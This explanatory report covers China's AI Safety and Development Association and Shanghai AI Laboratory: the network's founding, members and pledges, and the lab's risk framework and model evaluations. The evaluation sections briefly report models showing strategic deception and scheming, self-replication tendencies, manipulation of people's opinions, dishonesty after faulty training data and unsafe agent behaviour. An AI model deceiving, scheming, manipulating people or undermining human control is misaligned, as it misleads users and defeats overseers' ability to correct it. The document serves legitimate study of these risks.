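# Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China AI Safety and Development Association

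## What is the China AI Safety and Development Association, and how was it founded?

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of eight Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks that work on artificial intelligence (AI). Its members launched it on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in Paris. They present it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of the United Kingdom, the United States and other countries. One of the eight members is Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institution that builds AI models and studies their safety. The network exists mainly to represent China in talks with foreign institutes. It does not test AI models itself, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). That paper, written for the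 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, draws on dozens of interviews and remains the fullest account of the network's origins.

### AI safety institutes and China's absence

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that works to reduce the risks of AI, often those of the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024) divides their work into technical research, standards and international cooperation. The research includes safety evaluations, in which testers probe a model for dangerous abilities, such as making a cyberattack easier for a novice. The UK institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

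Canada, France and India later spread the job across existing organisations instead of building a new agency. The UK body is now called the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

China took part in the Bletchley summit and signed its declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models. But it was not a member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which grew out of that summit. When the US Commerce Department convened the network in San Francisco a year later, in November 2024, the ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Some Chinese experts joined individual sessions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from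 a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, attributes China's absence from the network at least partly to its lack of an AI safety institute.

That cannot be the whole explanation. Elmgren and Guest pointed out that month in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that Kenya and Australia were both invited, though neither had an institute at the time. They thought Beijing might also be holding back because it would be embarrassing to set up a body on a Western model and then be refused membership.

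### From a conference panel to Paris

The first public sign of a Chinese AI safety institute (AISI) came in June 2024, at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed lab. Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who warns of extreme AI risks, spoke on a panel about AI safety, and several Chinese panelists responded that they were enthusiastic about China having its own AISI. At another conference in July, China's only Turing Award winner, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and a former president of the technology company Baidu, Zhang Ya-Qin, openly argued for one.

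That same month the Communist Party's leadership held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets national goals for roughly the next five years. Its decision called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI", according to the official English translation cited in *AI Safety in China* (2025) by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that researches and convenes discussions on AI safety. The decision put AI safety alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. It did not mention an institute, and the official explainer covered jobs, privacy and international norms but not losing control of AI. Singer and colleagues therefore treat the decision as a signal that encouraged supporters of an AISI rather than a decision to create one.

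Local governments were already setting up their own bodies. Shanghai did so on 8 July 2024, a week before the plenum, and Beijing followed on 3 September with the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which calls itself Beijing-AISI. Elmgren and Guest saw the two as rivals for promotion to national status. Beijing-AISI hosted a meeting with the UK institute that October. Websites purporting to represent a Chinese AISI also appeared, and rumours circulated about who would lead the real one and what form it would take.

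Shanghai AI Laboratory was directly involved in the Shanghai bid. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* identifies the new body as the Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory, a partnership between Shanghai AI Laboratory's Governance Research Center and a municipal centre that tests and certifies information security. In its review of 2024, Concordia AI found no news of any activity at the new laboratory since its launch.

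In September 2024, Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who leads Beijing-AISI, gave a speech at the United Nations with a slide that described a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly analogous to an AISI. The network's name is an exact translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA adopted five months later. Zeng had announced a similar-sounding "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. It is not clear from Singer and colleagues' account whether CnAISDA grew out of either network. They describe several competing efforts, followed by months without any official word.

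New public information about the network appeared shortly before the Paris summit. A sparse English-language website went up at the start of 2025, and the summit's list of side events described the network as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". The network launched on 11 February at an event organised by the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a research lab that Yao leads, and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), a policy institute. I-AIIG's own report, *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), counts more than 60 experts, over 150 on-site registrations and an online audience above 140,000.

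Xue Lan, the dean of I-AIIG and an adviser to China's State Council, chaired the event and introduced the network as China's equivalent of an AISI. Yao spoke about the growth of Chinese safety research. Wei Liang, vice president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, described Chinese work on standards and industry pledges. The other Chinese speakers were the legal scholar Shen Weixing, the computer scientist Tang Jie, and Hu Guodong, who directs an AI evaluation laboratory at the industry ministry.

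Two foreign guests focused on extreme risks. Tegmark wanted powerful AI systems to meet safety standards before release, as new medicines must. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, argued that the few countries building frontier AI need to coordinate because of the danger of losing control of it. Shanghai AI Laboratory sent representatives, but I-AIIG does not list any of them as speakers.

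Accounts differ on the event's name. I-AIIG gives the event's theme as progress in AI technology and its application. Singer and colleagues give the title as "Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development", which is also the title of a document the network presented there.

### Members

The table follows the grouping in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

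| Type | Founding member | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | Tsinghua University | Home of I-AIIG and of the network's postal address |
| | Peking University | Has a research group on aligning AI with human values |
| | Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi is a professor there |
| State-backed labs | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Develops large models and hosts international safety discussions |
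| | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Builds models and evaluates their safety; Zhou Bowen is its director |
| | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Andrew Yao leads it |
| Government-affiliated think tanks | CAICT | Part of the industry ministry; evaluates AI systems |
| | China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Part of the industry ministry; supports industry associations |

Most of these members were predictable. In October 2024, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* identified five Chinese bodies as the most promising partners for foreign institutes, and four of them are now in the network: CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI and, through Tsinghua, I-AIIG. The fifth, the national standards committee TC260, is not a member. CCID's inclusion was surprising because it had little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to handle coordination, or to represent industrial development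 among members better known for their interest in safety.

The two local bodies that had seemed to be bidding for the national role are missing from the network. DigiChina noted the absence of Beijing-AISI and of "a similarly named Shanghai group" launched in July, a description that fits the Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory. However, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a partner in the Shanghai body, is a member, and the network's website lists Zeng Yi as an expert, along with Wei Kai of CAICT, the deputy director of Beijing-AISI. Neither rival became the national institute, but both have ties to the network, which fits the view of Singer and colleagues that the network form spared the government from having to choose a winner.

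### Structure and resources

CnAISDA is a coalition of organisations that keep their separate identities. At the launch, its website named ten experts without giving their roles, and it named no director. The listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. The newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author attended several side events in Paris, described a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. Four months later, Singer and colleagues could find no dedicated staff, research teams or budget. In October 2025, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written by the same three researchers for AI Frontiers, reported that the network still had no staff or budget of its own. The network also still lacked a Chinese-language website.

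The finding of October 2025 probably still holds, although the evidence from 2026 is thinner and nobody has published a fresh check. In March, I-AIIG (2026) reported that "experts from" CnAISDA had joined a meeting at Tsinghua with the Safe AI Forum, a foreign organisation that works on international AI governance. People were therefore still taking part under the network's name, though the network did not necessarily employ them, since its experts have always held posts at member institutions. In July, I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) carried the network's most recent description of itself, which lists the same eight members and again uses the phrase "collaborative network", with no mention of a secretariat, staff or budget. Three of the dialogue's four co-hosts were Tsinghua institutes.

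### Government backing

The network claimed official support from the start. In its report on the launch, I-AIIG described the members as acting "under the support of the Chinese government", and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, wrote in the *South China Morning Post* on 12 February 2025 that the network was "established with government support". Fu is influential in Chinese foreign policy circles and is honorary president of I-AIIG, but she no longer held government office when she wrote this. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing was in Paris for the summit as President Xi Jinping's special representative. But that spring, Concordia AI observed that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed the network.

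In July 2025, at a session the China AI Safety and Development Association organised at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Huo Fupeng confirmed that several institutions had established the association "with the support of the government". Huo directs the Center for Innovation-Driven Development at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) identifies Huo's statement as the first public confirmation by an official.

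Huo's statement confirms that the government approves of the network, but not which ministry, if any, oversees it or whether the network has authority to commit China to anything. A month earlier, Singer and colleagues had suggested the NDRC as a possible sponsor. Huo is an NDRC official, which fits that guess, but a conference appearance is weak evidence of a reporting line, and AI Frontiers still called the relationship ambiguous in the autumn.

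### Two names

The network's Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally the "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name replaces "network" with "association" and puts "safety" before "development". Singer and colleagues suggest that "association" may have helped avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They also suggest that the order may differ by audience, with safety first for foreigners and development first at home, where official policy gives the two equal weight.

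The second reading may credit the founders with more planning than they did, because at least some of the variation in the English name looks like loose translation. Tsinghua's English pages vary the order of "Safety" and "Development". I-AIIG's report on the launch has "Development and Safety" in its headline and "Safety and Development" in its last paragraph, and its March 2026 notice put development first again. Fu's article used "Network".

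The word 安全 (*ānquán*) is harder to translate because it means both "safety" and "security". It is the standard word in "AI safety", "national security" and "cybersecurity", and balancing development with 安全 is one of Xi's core political themes. Chinese institutions were also applying the word to AI before the international field of AI safety took its present shape. In 2018, CAICT published a framework for AI 安全, a term DigiChina translates as "AI security". The meaning of 安全 can be very broad. Concordia AI describes an essay from a think tank close to China's security authorities that lists AI's risks to national security, including deepfakes, cyberattacks, unexplainable models and the risk that China develops AI more slowly than other countries.

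## What does Shanghai AI Laboratory contribute?

Shanghai AI Laboratory tests other developers' models for dangerous abilities, while CnAISDA does no model testing. The lab and Concordia AI also wrote a framework for managing severe AI risks. The lab published this work under its own name rather than CnAISDA's, and its documented role in the network is small.

### A model developer that studies safety

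The lab is one of China's New R&D Institutes, a type of state-backed research body, according to the *Profile* of the lab that the Berlin think tank MERICS wrote shortly before the network's launch. Zhou Bowen has directed the lab since July 2024. He spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States, became chief scientist of its Watson Group, and later led AI research at the Chinese online retailer JD.com.

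Building AI remains a large part of the lab's work. In July 2026 Zhou announced a new platform to help scientists take an idea from hypothesis to physical experiment. *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当*, an interview by Fan and Jiang (2026), describes the lab as part of China's national strategic research force.

Analysts expected the lab to be part of any Chinese AISI because of its testing work. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, the online summary of Elmgren and Guest's 2024 paper, notes that safety was not the lab's stated focus and its main aims were to support Chinese industry and make technical breakthroughs. But the lab had already built OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating AI models, and two sets of safety tests. SALAD-Bench covers risks ranging from toxic content to help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and FLAMES measures how well a model's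 answers fit human values. IAPS found few examples of international engagement by the lab. MERICS called the lab "undoubtedly" an important player whichever form a Chinese institute took, and said the European AI Office lacked comparable technical depth.

The testing has since grown. By August 2025 nearly a hundred large models had gone through the lab's security testing platform, and the lab had given security training to more than 200 companies in Shanghai, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025). The lab also led the creation of a centre that evaluates medical models with more than 30 Shanghai hospitals. The article is promotional, comes from the state news agency, and gives the number of evaluations but not their results.

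### The lab's part in the network

The lab is a founding member, but no public source shows that it led the founding. It has had a visible role at two of the network's later events. The first was the session at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in July 2025 where the network released the Commitments Framework, its voluntary pledges for AI companies. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, led the presentation with representatives of the lab, Tsinghua and CCID, according to CAICT's account, which Secrss republished in *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025). The text of the pledges names CAICT as the body in charge, so the lab was helping to present another member's project. Concordia AI reported that at the same session, the NDRC's Huo Fupeng praised the lab's "45-degree law" as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety.

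The second event was the network's closed-door dialogue in July 2026, where Xu Jia, a researcher at the lab, gave a talk on a "Safety Capability Maturity Model" for AI. I-AIIG names the model in its report on the dialogue but does not explain it. In software engineering, a maturity model grades how well an organisation manages a process, usually on a scale of levels. The lab's model presumably grades organisations on their safety practices in a similar way, rather than grading individual AI systems.

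### The AI-45° Law

Zhou proposed the AI-45° Law, a principle rather than a scientific law, in a speech at WAIC in July 2024, soon after becoming director. It holds that safety should improve in step with capability, following a 45-degree line on a graph with AI performance on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. According to Xinhua Silk Road, short-term departures from the line are acceptable but long ones in either direction are not. If safety lags for long, the technology becomes dangerous, and if it runs far ahead, it holds back development and industrial use.

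Zhou has used the law to argue for more safety work. In the 2024 speech, Zhou said that the industry was investing too little in safety compared with performance, and called for a rebalancing. But the law itself also treats too much caution as a failure, which fits official Chinese policy. Zhou made the same point in 2026, when he told Fan and Jiang that AI governance is like mountain climbing, where climbers should neither ignore danger to reach the summit nor stand still for the sake of safety.

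The law is hard to apply as a measurement because the angle of a line on a graph depends on the units of its axes, and AI safety has no agreed unit. Until somebody defines one, nobody can say whether a particular model is above or below the line.

The lab's paper on the law also proposes a research plan called the Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI (artificial general intelligence), which sorts safety techniques into three layers. Techniques in the "approximate alignment" layer, such as training a model on examples of good behaviour, make the model roughly follow human values. Those in the "intervenable" layer let people inspect and correct the system more precisely. In the "reflectable" layer, the system examines its own reasoning and its understanding of what people want.

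Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay, credits the lab with much of China's best work on testing for dangerous capabilities but criticises the ladder. It points out that the lab puts some similar techniques in different layers. "Unlearning", which often means training a model to avoid unwanted behaviour, is in the lowest layer, while training on human feedback is in the middle one. Some other entries, such as understanding a model's internal workings, are research goals rather than working methods. The essay concludes that the ladder identifies useful areas of research but is not a detailed plan for making AGI safe.

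In July 2025 Zhou presented SafeWork, a set of projects meant to put the law into practice. One of them, SafeWork-R1, is a model that the lab trained to reason about safety. Zhou says such work aims to move from "making AI safe" to "making safe AI", but Logogram found no obvious fundamental difference between the model's training and that of other leading models. Another project, SafeWork-F1, is the risk framework, which gives developers much more specific guidance than the law does.

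### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

In July 2025, the lab and Concordia AI released version 1.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for developers of general-purpose models. Concordia AI calls it China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from such models, though as co-author it is not neutral. The framework has six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the risks, evaluating them against the thresholds, reducing them, and governing the whole process.

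The thresholds are the core of the framework. A red line marks an outcome that developers must not allow, and a yellow line before it is an early warning. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the lab's first evaluation report, uses the three zones these lines create. In the green zone, a developer can deploy a model as normal, with continued monitoring. In the yellow zone it should strengthen safeguards and restrict deployment, and in the red zone it should suspend development, deployment or both. No regulator enforces the framework, so the developer would decide whether to suspend.

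To judge how close a model is to a line, the framework considers three factors, abbreviated as E-T-C:

- **Deployment environment:** where and how people use the model, including who the users are, what rules apply and what oversight exists.
- **Threat source:** where the danger comes from, such as a malicious user or the model's own tendency to undermine human control.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do that would make the harm possible.

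The combination matters because the danger of a capability can depend on the setting. A model that is good at finding software flaws poses less risk in a company's monitored security team than on a public service with no checks on its users.

AI45Lab's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, sorts risks into four domains: misuse, loss of control, accidents, and systemic risks that arise when institutions do not keep up with the technology. The lab's tests cover seven more specific areas, from cyberattacks to collusion between AI agents. None of these clearly corresponds to accidents, such as a critical infrastructure failure caused by a model's misjudgement.

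### The evaluation of July 2025

The lab published its first evaluation report alongside the framework. The report covered 18 leading models, and some Concordia AI staff contributed to it. For cyberattacks, the lab gave models security puzzles and tested whether they could carry out an attack on their own. For biological and chemical risks, it tested models' hazardous knowledge, whether they refused inappropriate requests, and how well they found errors in laboratory procedures. For persuasion, it measured how far a model could shift the opinions of people or other models in conversation.

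No model crossed a red line, but models reached the yellow zone in several areas. The table shows the results from Chen and colleagues and which areas the lab updated in February 2026.

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 | Updated in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line | Yes |
| Biological and chemical risks | The lab could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone | No |
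| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models were in the yellow zone | Yes |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models were in the green zone, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone | Yes |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line | Yes |
| Self-replication | Most models were in the green zone, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone | Yes |
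| Collusion | The report's summary does not give a zone | No |

The persuasion result is the clearest warning of the seven. The biological and chemical result is uncertain, and the lab said it would need more detailed threat modelling before it could make further claims. The results apply to models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

According to Zhou's publications page at Tsinghua, international AI safety institutions have adopted *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The entry does not name them, so the claim is weak evidence of influence abroad.

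### Version 1.5

The lab updated the evaluation in February 2026 with version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models available by the end of January. Eight came from Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot. The other five, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, came from US companies. None was the lab's own, so the lab acted as an outside tester, as an AISI would. However, version 1.5 does not show how the lab's own models would score.

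The new version updated five of the seven areas and left out collusion and biological and chemical risks. The omission of biological and chemical risks is important because the lab had been least certain about them in 2025.

In cybersecurity, the lab expanded its tests of autonomous attacks to 32 environments. In a separate set of security puzzles, models quickly solved the easy and moderately difficult ones but consistently failed those that needed long-term planning. They often succeeded at the first attempt or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their own mistakes. These findings describe models as of January 2026 and are not a guide to later ones.

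Other results were more worrying. Newer reasoning models were significantly more persuasive than earlier ones. Models became dishonest about unrelated subjects when just 1–5% of their training data was faulty. Agents that built up their own memories and tools sometimes developed unsafe behaviors, and safety reminders gave only superficial protection. The lab also monitored agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but saw no clear decline in safety there.

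Version 1.5 also tested remedies, its main change in purpose. One training method cut the effect of manipulation on models' opinions by up to 62%, without weakening their general abilities. Another method, which set an attacking AI team against a defending one, improved the repair of security flaws. Reducing the share of faulty training data made models only slightly more honest.

### Framework 2.0 and open models

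The lab and Concordia AI issued the latest version of the framework, 2.0, in July 2026. It probably came out around that year's WAIC, where several safety reports were released at a forum on frontier AI and agents on 19 July, according to Sina's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026). The lab's project page still lists version 1.5 as the current evaluation.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion document that Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese model developer Z.AI, describes version 2.0, which keeps the six stages and sets specific red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

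The companion document addresses a serious gap in how version 2.0 handles open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Many of the measures in version 2.0 assume that a developer can restrict access to its model, monitor its use or withdraw it. A developer can do none of these things once it has released the weights, and users can remove the model's safeguards. The gap matters especially in China, where many leading developers release open-weight models. Six of the eight Chinese models in version 1.5 were open.

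Tse and colleagues keep the red and yellow lines but recommend more cautious triggers for open models before release. They also add societal resilience to E-T-C as a fourth factor. Z.AI's involvement shows that at least one major Chinese developer was willing to help adapt the lab's approach, but not that Z.AI applies the framework to its own releases.

### Zhou and China's AI safety standards

In March 2026 TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee and China's main body for AI safety standards, announced a working group dedicated to AI safety, WG9, with Zhou as chair. The role gives Zhou a more direct way to influence Chinese policy. TC260 had previously handled most of its AI safety work in a group that also covered other new technologies, such as quantum computing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* interprets the change as a sign that AI safety is becoming a higher priority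 for the committee.

The four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency response team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre that evaluates information security. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising one another's evaluation results. In April TC260 published its priorities for the year:

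- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing the maturity of AI security capabilities
- the security of AI services that imitate people
- the safety of AI agents
- safety guardrails
- data security and personal information

The priority on maturity may explain Xu Jia's talk at the network's dialogue three months later. If the lab's maturity model is part of the standards work, the network gave the lab a place to present it to foreign visitors, while TC260 would make any decisions about it. No source confirms the link, but the subject and timing fit.

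WG9 probably gives the lab more influence inside China than the network does. WG9 can draft national standards, whereas the network has no known power to set rules and its pledges are voluntary. WG9's parent committee, TC260, sits under the Cyberspace Administration of China, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The lab also had links to the Cyberspace Administration before WG9 existed. China Daily (2025) reported that the regulator's website published a commentary that year by Wang Yingchun, a lab researcher, who praised a national AI safety framework for aiming to keep the technology under human control.

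However, the position belongs to Zhou rather than the lab, and Zhou shares the leadership with officials from security bodies whose concerns are broader than frontier AI. Most of the published priorities concern everyday products and data rather than catastrophic risk. TC260 has also dropped such risks from a standard before. IAPS found that an early draft of the committee's technical standard for generative AI mentioned deception by AI and biological weapons, but that the first draft of the more authoritative national version left out long-term risks.

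Concordia AI suggested watching for a revised AI Safety Standards System from TC260, the committee's plan for which standards to write. The 2025 version was meant to implement TC260's first AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024. TC260 has since updated that framework twice, most recently in September 2026, so a new plan from WG9 would show how far the standards reflect Zhou's concern with frontier risks.

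## What has the network promised, and what has it done?

CnAISDA has made two main sets of promises. At its launch in Paris in February 2025, it presented six proposals for international cooperation, and that July its members released the Commitments Framework, seven voluntary pledges for Chinese AI companies. The network has since held events and kept some contact with foreign experts, but it has published almost none of the technical work the two documents call for.

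### The Paris initiative

Singer and colleagues reprint the launch document, the Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development, in English and Chinese. Its six proposals are, in short:

1. Build a global framework for AI safety, with the United Nations at the centre and AI safety institutes in an active role.
2. Cooperate against misuse, including disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists and organised criminals.
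3. Agree on red lines for the gravest risks and set early-warning thresholds.
4. Share information on safety standards, regulation and research.
5. Cooperate on safety technology through international research networks and expert panels that assess risks.
6. Help developing countries govern AI, partly by building platforms for safety testing.

The third proposal goes furthest. In the English version, scientists and governments would set "early warning thresholds" for systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's survival. The Chinese version calls for early warning (预警) of such systems but does not mention thresholds. A threshold is fixed in advance, so outsiders can later check whether a model has reached it, whereas a warning can rest on a judgement made at the time. Neither version specifies exactly who would set the thresholds, what they would measure or what should happen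 when a model reaches one.

The network has not published any thresholds, but people and institutions close to it have since worked on the same idea under other names. Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework, with its yellow and red lines, comes closest to the thresholds that the initiative describes. In July 2025 Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and some of the lab's scientists signed the "Shanghai Consensus", a statement by Chinese and foreign experts. According to Concordia AI's summary, the statement called for red lines on AI behaviour that others could verify.

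Under the first proposal, governments would consult one another at the UN, while the institutes would organise dialogue on common risks and share good practice. This division suits China, which has a strong position at the UN but was outside the international network of institutes. Duncan Cass-Beggs took a different view at the launch event, arguing that the UN's role in dealing with AI's challenges was still limited and that a global network of institutes would be key, according to I-AIIG. The UN has made some progress since then. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. No public source credits CnAISDA with a part in either.

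The same proposal calls for the international community to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. This is hard to reconcile with China's many open-weight releases, which developers cannot withdraw. Fu Ying defended open models in the article that announced the network. She accepted that they may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. The initiative does not mention open models.

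All six proposals call for joint action, and most address governments or "the international community". They set no deadlines and give no task to any of the eight members. So nobody can fairly accuse the network of breaking them, and they are of little use for judging its progress.

### The plenary of July 2025

The network's first large public event after the launch was a three-hour plenary on "Development and Safety" at WAIC on 26 July 2025. Four winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, took part: Yao, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and David Patterson. Wu Wei, the executive vice mayor of Shanghai, opened the session by calling for an urgent global consensus on AI safety. An NDRC official then confirmed the government's support for the network.

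Concordia AI points out that none of WAIC's main forums or plenaries had focused explicitly on safety before. Safety became more prominent, but the number of forums on AI safety and governance across the whole conference rose only from 15 the year before to 16, by Concordia AI's count. AI Frontiers reported that the network hosted several well-attended panels, on topics such as the risks that arise when many AI agents interact and technical ways to verify international agreements. Many people in the audience were probably hearing these ideas for the first time.

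The most notable warning came from CAICT's Yu Xiaohui, who said that advanced AI could be misused in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The warning matters because CAICT has an important role in setting China's AI standards. Yet the Commitments Framework that Yu presented at the same session does not mention these weapons.

### The seven pledges

The Framework revises the China AI Industry Alliance's (AIIA) *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), a set of six pledges that 17 companies endorsed on 24 December 2024. AIIA is an industry body that works closely with CAICT, and Yu is AIIA's secretary-general. The table compares the 2024 text with the 2025 version, which CAICT's announcement on Secrss gives in full.

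| Pledge | What a company promises | Change in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety teams | Name a person responsible for safety, set its own risk baselines and manage risk from development to deployment | None of substance |
| 2. Testing | Have specialists attack a model to find its weaknesses ("red-teaming") before each release or update | None of substance |
| 3. Data security | Detect tampering with training data, and protect trade secrets and users' data | None of substance |
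| 4. Infrastructure security | Test its systems for weaknesses and prepare for incidents | None of substance |
| 5. Transparency | Disclose its safety measures and its models' abilities, limits and risks | None of substance |
| 6. Frontier safety | Do research on frontier safety and prevent misuse in high-risk settings | Rewritten |
| 7. International cooperation | Join global dialogues, share experience of managing risk and improve public understanding of AI | New |

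The sixth pledge became broader and less specific. The 2024 version was about research and asked companies to assess bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and in AI that operates machines such as robots. The new version adds a duty to prevent risks as well as study them, and it focuses on misuse. However, it drops the earlier examples, including the only reference in either text to AI that people might be unable to control. It also leaves "frontier fields" and "high-risk scenarios" undefined, so each company can decide what they cover.

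The seventh pledge brings the text closer to the network's purpose of talking to foreign counterparts. It is easy to keep, because a company arguably fulfills part of it by sending a speaker to an international conference.

The Chinese companies' promises had a foreign model, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the Seoul text and China's 2024 version strongly similar, including on red-teaming, transparency and internal safety teams. But the Seoul signatories also promised to define severe-risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures. The Chinese pledges instead call for "realistic" risk baselines and do not commit a company to delay or withdraw a model that fails its tests. The 2025 revision did not close this gap, even though the network had called for early-warning thresholds in Paris five months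 earlier.

### Who is bound

The pledges are not legally binding. The network's members launched the Framework, CAICT runs it, and companies sign up and are supposed to carry it out. The 2025 preamble blurs these roles. In the 2024 text, "we" meant the companies, but the 2025 preamble says that members of the network launch the pledges and then includes a promise to treat them as "our code of conduct". Read literally, this would commit universities and think tanks to rules written for businesses.

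Shanghai AI Laboratory helped present the Framework but is not on the published lists of signatories. The pledges would make sense for the lab because it builds and releases models, and the record contains no explanation for its absence. The most likely reason is that AIIA designed the pledges for companies, and the lab is a state-backed research institution.

The original 17 signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek, whose legal name appears in one English translation as "DeepQuest". By July 2025 five more had joined: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms company ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of the five is known as a leading developer of frontier models. Moonshot, a major developer whose model the lab tested in 2026, is on neither list.

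AI Frontiers seems to contradict this. In October 2025 it reported that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round of commitments", meaning the version released at WAIC. The discrepancy probably depends on what counts as signing. CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, counted 22 signatories, which matches the original 17 plus the five newcomers. But it listed all 22 under the December 2024 text and mentioned the Framework separately, without naming any signatories for it. DeepSeek therefore signed the first version, and there is no sign that it has withdrawn. It is unclear whether any company has separately signed the second, so DeepSeek's absence from that round is only weak evidence that it has lost interest in safety.

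### Have the companies complied?

According to Concordia AI, CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on matters such as how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used in safety tests. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and cited the frameworks published by OpenAI and Anthropic as examples.

In July 2025, CAICT and AIIA published the results on a website, as short summaries of 43 practices. CAICT says 18 companies contributed, so at least four of the 22 signatories did not. The practices include safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. Concordia AI judged the summaries relatively generic and found little detail on what individual companies do. The summaries cover six pledges but not the seventh. If each practice came from only one company, the companies contributed fewer than three practices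 each, on average, across those six pledges.

Readers of the website can therefore learn that signatories have safety teams and test their models, but not whether a particular model passed, what counted as a failure or whether a failure ever delayed a release. CAICT's January 2026 report also suggests that there is little material on severe risks. It uses Alibaba as its example of how a company can set limits on ordinary risks, such as breaches of privacy and copyright, but its example for frontier risks is OpenAI, which has not signed the Chinese pledges.

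Nobody has publicly checked whether the disclosures are true. When CAICT announced the Framework, it planned to use disclosure and "test verification" to put the Framework into practice. In a report six months later, CAICT still described such testing as something the industry could do in future, for example through controlled trials or work with third parties. The report relied on the disclosures of July 2025, and no second round of disclosures has been reported since.

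The record on the Seoul commitments gives some reason for doubt. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed those as well, and AI Frontiers found in October 2025 that none had fulfilled them. Compliance was also patchy among signatories outside China.

### The closed-door dialogue of July 2026

A year after the plenary, the network returned to WAIC for a smaller event, an evening dialogue on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure on 18 July 2026. More than 70 people attended. I-AIIG reports that they included members of conference delegations from the UK, the US, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. I-AIIG does not say whether any of them worked for an AI safety institute.

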